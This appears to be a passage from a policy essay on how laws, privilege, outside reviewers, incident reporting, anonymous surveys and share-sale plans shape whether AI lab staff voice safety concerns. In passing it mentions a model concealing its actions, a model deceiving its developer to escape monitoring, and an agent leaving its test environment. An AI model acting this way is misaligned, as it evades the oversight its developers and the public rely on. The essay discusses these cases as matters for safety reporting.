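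Anthropic's employees gained a federal protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids public companies to retaliate against staff who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in a large case. An engineer who believes the company has misled investors about its safeguards is therefore better protected than one who believes only that the safeguards are bad.

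### Use in a lawsuit

Suppose an engineer complains through her company's internal channel, and the company neither fires her nor fixes the problem. A year later the model causes an accident. Nothing in SB 53 keeps her complaint from the victims' lawyers, who can ask the company for its copy, and her name may then come out in court. If the company had fired her, she would have had to disclose much of the complaint herself to win her retaliation case.

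Laws against retaliation reduce employees' reasons to stay silent more than their reasons to raise concerns in conversation instead of in writing, because a manager who would never punish anyone may still prefer to hear bad news over the phone.

Lawmakers can restrict how people use a document without hiding the facts behind it. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports in lawsuits for damages, though they may use its investigators' factual findings. The federal rules of evidence also stop a plaintiff from proving negligence by showing that a company made its product safer after an accident, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. No comparable rule covers the judgments AI staff make about a model before anything goes wrong.

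### Testing directed by lawyers

Developers who want to keep findings out of court can have lawyers run the tests. Eichen and colleagues think the company has the clearest claim to privilege if outside counsel performs the tests. Otherwise, they recommend that outside counsel hire and direct the testers, under a letter stating that the work will help the lawyers give legal advice. A different team, and preferably a different vendor, does the company's ordinary testing. The testers link each finding to a possible legal problem, such as discrimination or copyright infringement, and only employees who need the results may see them.

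Attorney-client privilege could make testers franker in writing, since they have less reason to fear that a plaintiff will quote them. In *Upjohn* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell their company's lawyers. But the privilege belongs to the company, and company lawyers now routinely warn the people they interview that the company alone decides whether to waive it. The company could later give an engineer's candid statements to prosecutors to protect itself.

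The need for secrecy also limits who can learn from the tests. A tester who finds that a model conceals what it is doing may not be free to tell a colleague building a new version unless the lawyers agree that the colleague needs to know. In the aviation case, United's warning at least reached all of its own pilots.

Outsiders learn even less because a partial disclosure can waive the privilege. Eichen and colleagues warn that a court is more likely to find a waiver if the company reveals only the favorable parts or seems to be seeking an advantage. A company does both if it reports in a system card that lawyer-directed tests found nothing alarming. A cautious company would therefore leave those tests out of the card, so the regulators and customers the evidence was supposed to convince would never see it.

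A developer in California cannot keep everything under legal privilege, because it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments that its own safety framework calls for. It could run a superficial assessment for publication and a thorough one with its lawyers. But if the thorough one found a serious danger, the published summary might become a misleading statement under SB 53, and the company could not easily prove its good faith without revealing what the lawyers knew.

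### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

A company can instead show its evidence to an outsider who promises to keep the details secret. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the two signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement. From 6 March, a small METR team could read an internal document supporting the report and discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review and, because the process was still a pilot, veto its publication.

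Anthropic removed nothing. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. When METR dropped objections that it expected Anthropic to resolve by correcting the report, it listed them in an appendix that readers can see. A reviewer who expects to work with the company again may still soften a draft without being asked. METR says it wants future agreements to let the company redact material but not block publication.

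These terms protected Anthropic's documents much more than its employees. METR's account of the process mentions no private interviews with the sixteen people who answered the survey. Both the company and the reviewer can read messages in a joint Slack channel, so an engineer who felt that a follow-up message had pushed her to change her answer would have had to complain in front of colleagues.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator who works on site can overhear doubts that staff would not put in a questionnaire, and can ask about them the same day. But staff can speak to the evaluator without management seeing it only if the agreement with the evaluator provides for that. They would need a phone or email account that the company does not run, and confidentiality agreements that permit the conversation.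 The evaluator would need the right to withhold names and notes from the company.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full-time at every operating American nuclear plant. Workers can take safety concerns to them, and federal law forbids the plant operator to retaliate, though colleagues may still notice who visits the inspector's office. The inspectors' independence is easier to trust because the government pays them and the operator cannot remove them. An evaluator whose access depends on an AI developer's goodwill has a career reason to avoid conflict with the company, and an engineer may wonder whether the evaluator will risk a dispute over her remark.

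Staff who can talk frankly with an evaluator could also stop putting their concerns in writing inside the company. If an engineer tells only the evaluator that she puts the chance of danger at 60 percent, the evaluator is better informed, but the engineer's managers can say that nobody warned them. The evaluator would then have to pass on what she said without naming her, which is difficult when few people could have said it.

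### Incident reports modelled on aviation

Several researchers have proposed that AI developers and users report incidents to a shared system, as pilots do. Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database on that model in 2020. It draws largely on news coverage, so it contains few of the near misses that only staff would know about. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET proposed in 2024 that governments combine compulsory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. In 2025 Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries to work out what a US system for AI should include, such as whether people could report anonymously.

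Their evidence comes from other industries, where systems that promise protection to staff who report incidents have run for decades and uncovered hazards. The authors had no AI developer with such a system to study. Reporting can also fail in those industries. Hospital staff did not record 86 percent of harmful events in one federal study, and a system can collect reports that nobody acts on.

California's existing system captures few near misses. Developers must report harm that results from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. The only incidents they must report without actual harm are those in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent left its test environment, touched nothing important and stopped, the company would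 probably have nothing to report. Aviation investigators want to hear about the equivalent event, in which a plane descends too early and misses the mountain.

The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report incidents and submit to independent verification, and Trahan's rewrite would expand the reporting. But the companies would file these reports, so an engineer's account would go through her employer first. A NASA-style system would take her account directly, remove her name and have no power over her career. It would do the most to keep staff from staying silent about events, but it still wouldn't collect their forecasts.

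### Surveys that hide individual answers

Randomized response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, can protect people who answer a sensitive question even if they do not trust whoever collects the forms. In a common version, each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If an engineer's yes later leaks, she can say it came from the coin.

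Suppose 30 percent of staff believe that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Half of all staff get heads and say yes whatever they believe, and another 15 percent get tails and say yes because they believe it, so about 65 percent say yes. An analyst can subtract 50 from 65 and double the result to recover the true 30 percent.

Doubling the result also doubles the random error. With *n* respondents, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × 2 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / *n*).

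| Respondents | Margin with the coin | Margin if everyone simply told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47 points | 22 points |
| 400 | 9 points | 4 points |

With 16 respondents, a true share of 30 percent could easily produce an estimate of 70 percent or one below zero. The estimate is negative when fewer than eight people answer yes, which would happen by chance about one time in 15. Sixteen answers given with the coin flip provide about as much information as four truthful answers given without it.

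The coin is worth using when many people would otherwise lie. If 30 percent of staff are worried but half of them would deny it on an ordinary form, that survey would show 15 percent, however many people answered. Among 400 staff, it is reasonable to accept a 9-point margin of error to remove a 15-point error. Among 16, the coin adds far more error than it removes.

The coin-flip method protects only people who answer yes. Everyone who gets heads says yes whatever they believe, so a no is always sincere, and it may be the awkward answer at a company where alarm has become respectable. A yes-or-no question also loses the finer scale that METR asked for, and nobody can ask an engineer to explain a yes that may have come from the coin.

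A small group of experts therefore needs a trusted third party more than it needs statistical noise. An outsider could interview all sixteen by name, ask each person why they answered as they did, and give the company only the totals and a few reasons with identifying details removed. Redwood Research's proposal for standard interviews across companies is similar.

A court can override the outsider's promise of confidentiality. Boston College recorded former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland on the understanding that their interviews would stay sealed until their deaths. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting for the British authorities, demanded some of the tapes, and the courts made the college hand several over. An interviewer of AI staff could reduce this danger by destroying the list that links names to answers on a date fixed in advance, before any lawsuit is expected. NASA does something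 similar when it returns the part of a safety report that carries the pilot's name. The drawback is that nobody could later ask an engineer whether she had changed her mind since the interview.

A developer could make some improvements without outsiders or a new law. It could adopt the neutral wording, finer answer scale and larger sample that METR recommended. It could also publish everyone's first and revised answers side by side, with the reason for each change, and ask people on both sides the same follow-up questions. This would make slanted answers easier to detect, because readers could see whether the changes mostly favored the company. In a group of sixteen, though, an unusual figure such as 85 percent may identify someone known for giving that figure, so the company might have to publish ranges.

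### Anthropic's preset share sales

Insider-trading law gives companies a separate reason to keep staff uninformed. Employees generally may not sell shares while they know something important that investors do not, such as that a major release will be delayed because a model failed its safety tests. The more widely a company shares such news, the more people could break the law.

Anthropic requires most employees to sell their shares on a schedule. Under a 10b5-1 plan, named after an SEC rule, an employee with no inside information sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and the sale goes ahead whatever she learns later. Mint reported when Anthropic went public in November 2026 that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that they need a plan, and many must wait 60 days before selling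 under it, twice the legal minimum. Companies usually reserve such plans for senior executives.

According to Mint, the policy is also meant to let executives discuss sensitive information with employees more openly. That explanation comes from Business Insider and Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, not from Anthropic. When Reuters relayed the first report of the idea in July, the only reason it gave was to avoid insider-trading concerns.

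If it works as described, the policy could keep some frank discussion in official meetings that would otherwise move to small private groups. It mainly frees executives to talk to staff. An engineer who wants to warn executives gains less, because a plaintiff can still obtain her warning and her wealth still depends on the share price. Suppose her shares were worth $2 million at the listing and she has sold 45 percent of them. If her warning delays a release and the price falls by a tenth, she loses $110,000 on her remaining shares, and she cannot sell them early to avoid the loss. She could still delay the warning until after her next scheduled sale.

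The rule may be hardest to use for the staff whose judgments matter most. People who work on unreleased models nearly always know something that investors do not, so they may struggle to find a time when they can honestly set up a plan.

### Who benefits from a safe harbor

Many of these arrangements mainly protect the company. SB 53's exemption for honest and reasonable statements gives developers a defence. An early version of SB 813 would have helped developers approved by private certifiers defend themselves against injury claims. Employees may gain little, since a company that is legally protected when it reports an engineer's doubts can still sideline that engineer. People injured by a model may lose evidence or compensation.

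Supporters of legal privilege for AI developers' internal assessments can argue that engineers often stay silent because their company fears lawsuits. A manager who expects every written doubt to appear in a lawsuit will discourage staff from writing doubts down, and a law against retaliation cannot easily address subtle signs of disapproval. Evidence from environmental audits supports part of this argument. Companies in states that made audits privileged seem to have had fewer violations, but they did not disclose more to regulators. A similar privilege for AI developers might therefore improve what staff tell their managers and leave outsiders no better informed.

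Lawmakers could reduce that problem by attaching conditions to the protection. A developer might keep it only if it preserved staff's original answers, let an outside reviewer read them and did not punish anyone for giving them. It would lose the protection if it ignored a serious warning. The protection could also be narrow, so that a plaintiff could not quote an engineer's opinion but could still obtain the logs and question the engineer under oath. Companies would probably prefer full immunity, and some might choose to write nothing down.

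The nearest working example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share technical details of cyber threats with the government or one another. MeriTalk reports that 35 business associations asked Congress in November 2026 to extend it for ten years, arguing that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty. The associations have an interest in the extension because they represent the companies the law protects. The law lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress revived it, which may provide a better test. If companies shared much less in those weeks, that would support the associations' claim, but a government shutdown at the same time could also explain the drop, because it sent home many of the officials who would have received the reports.
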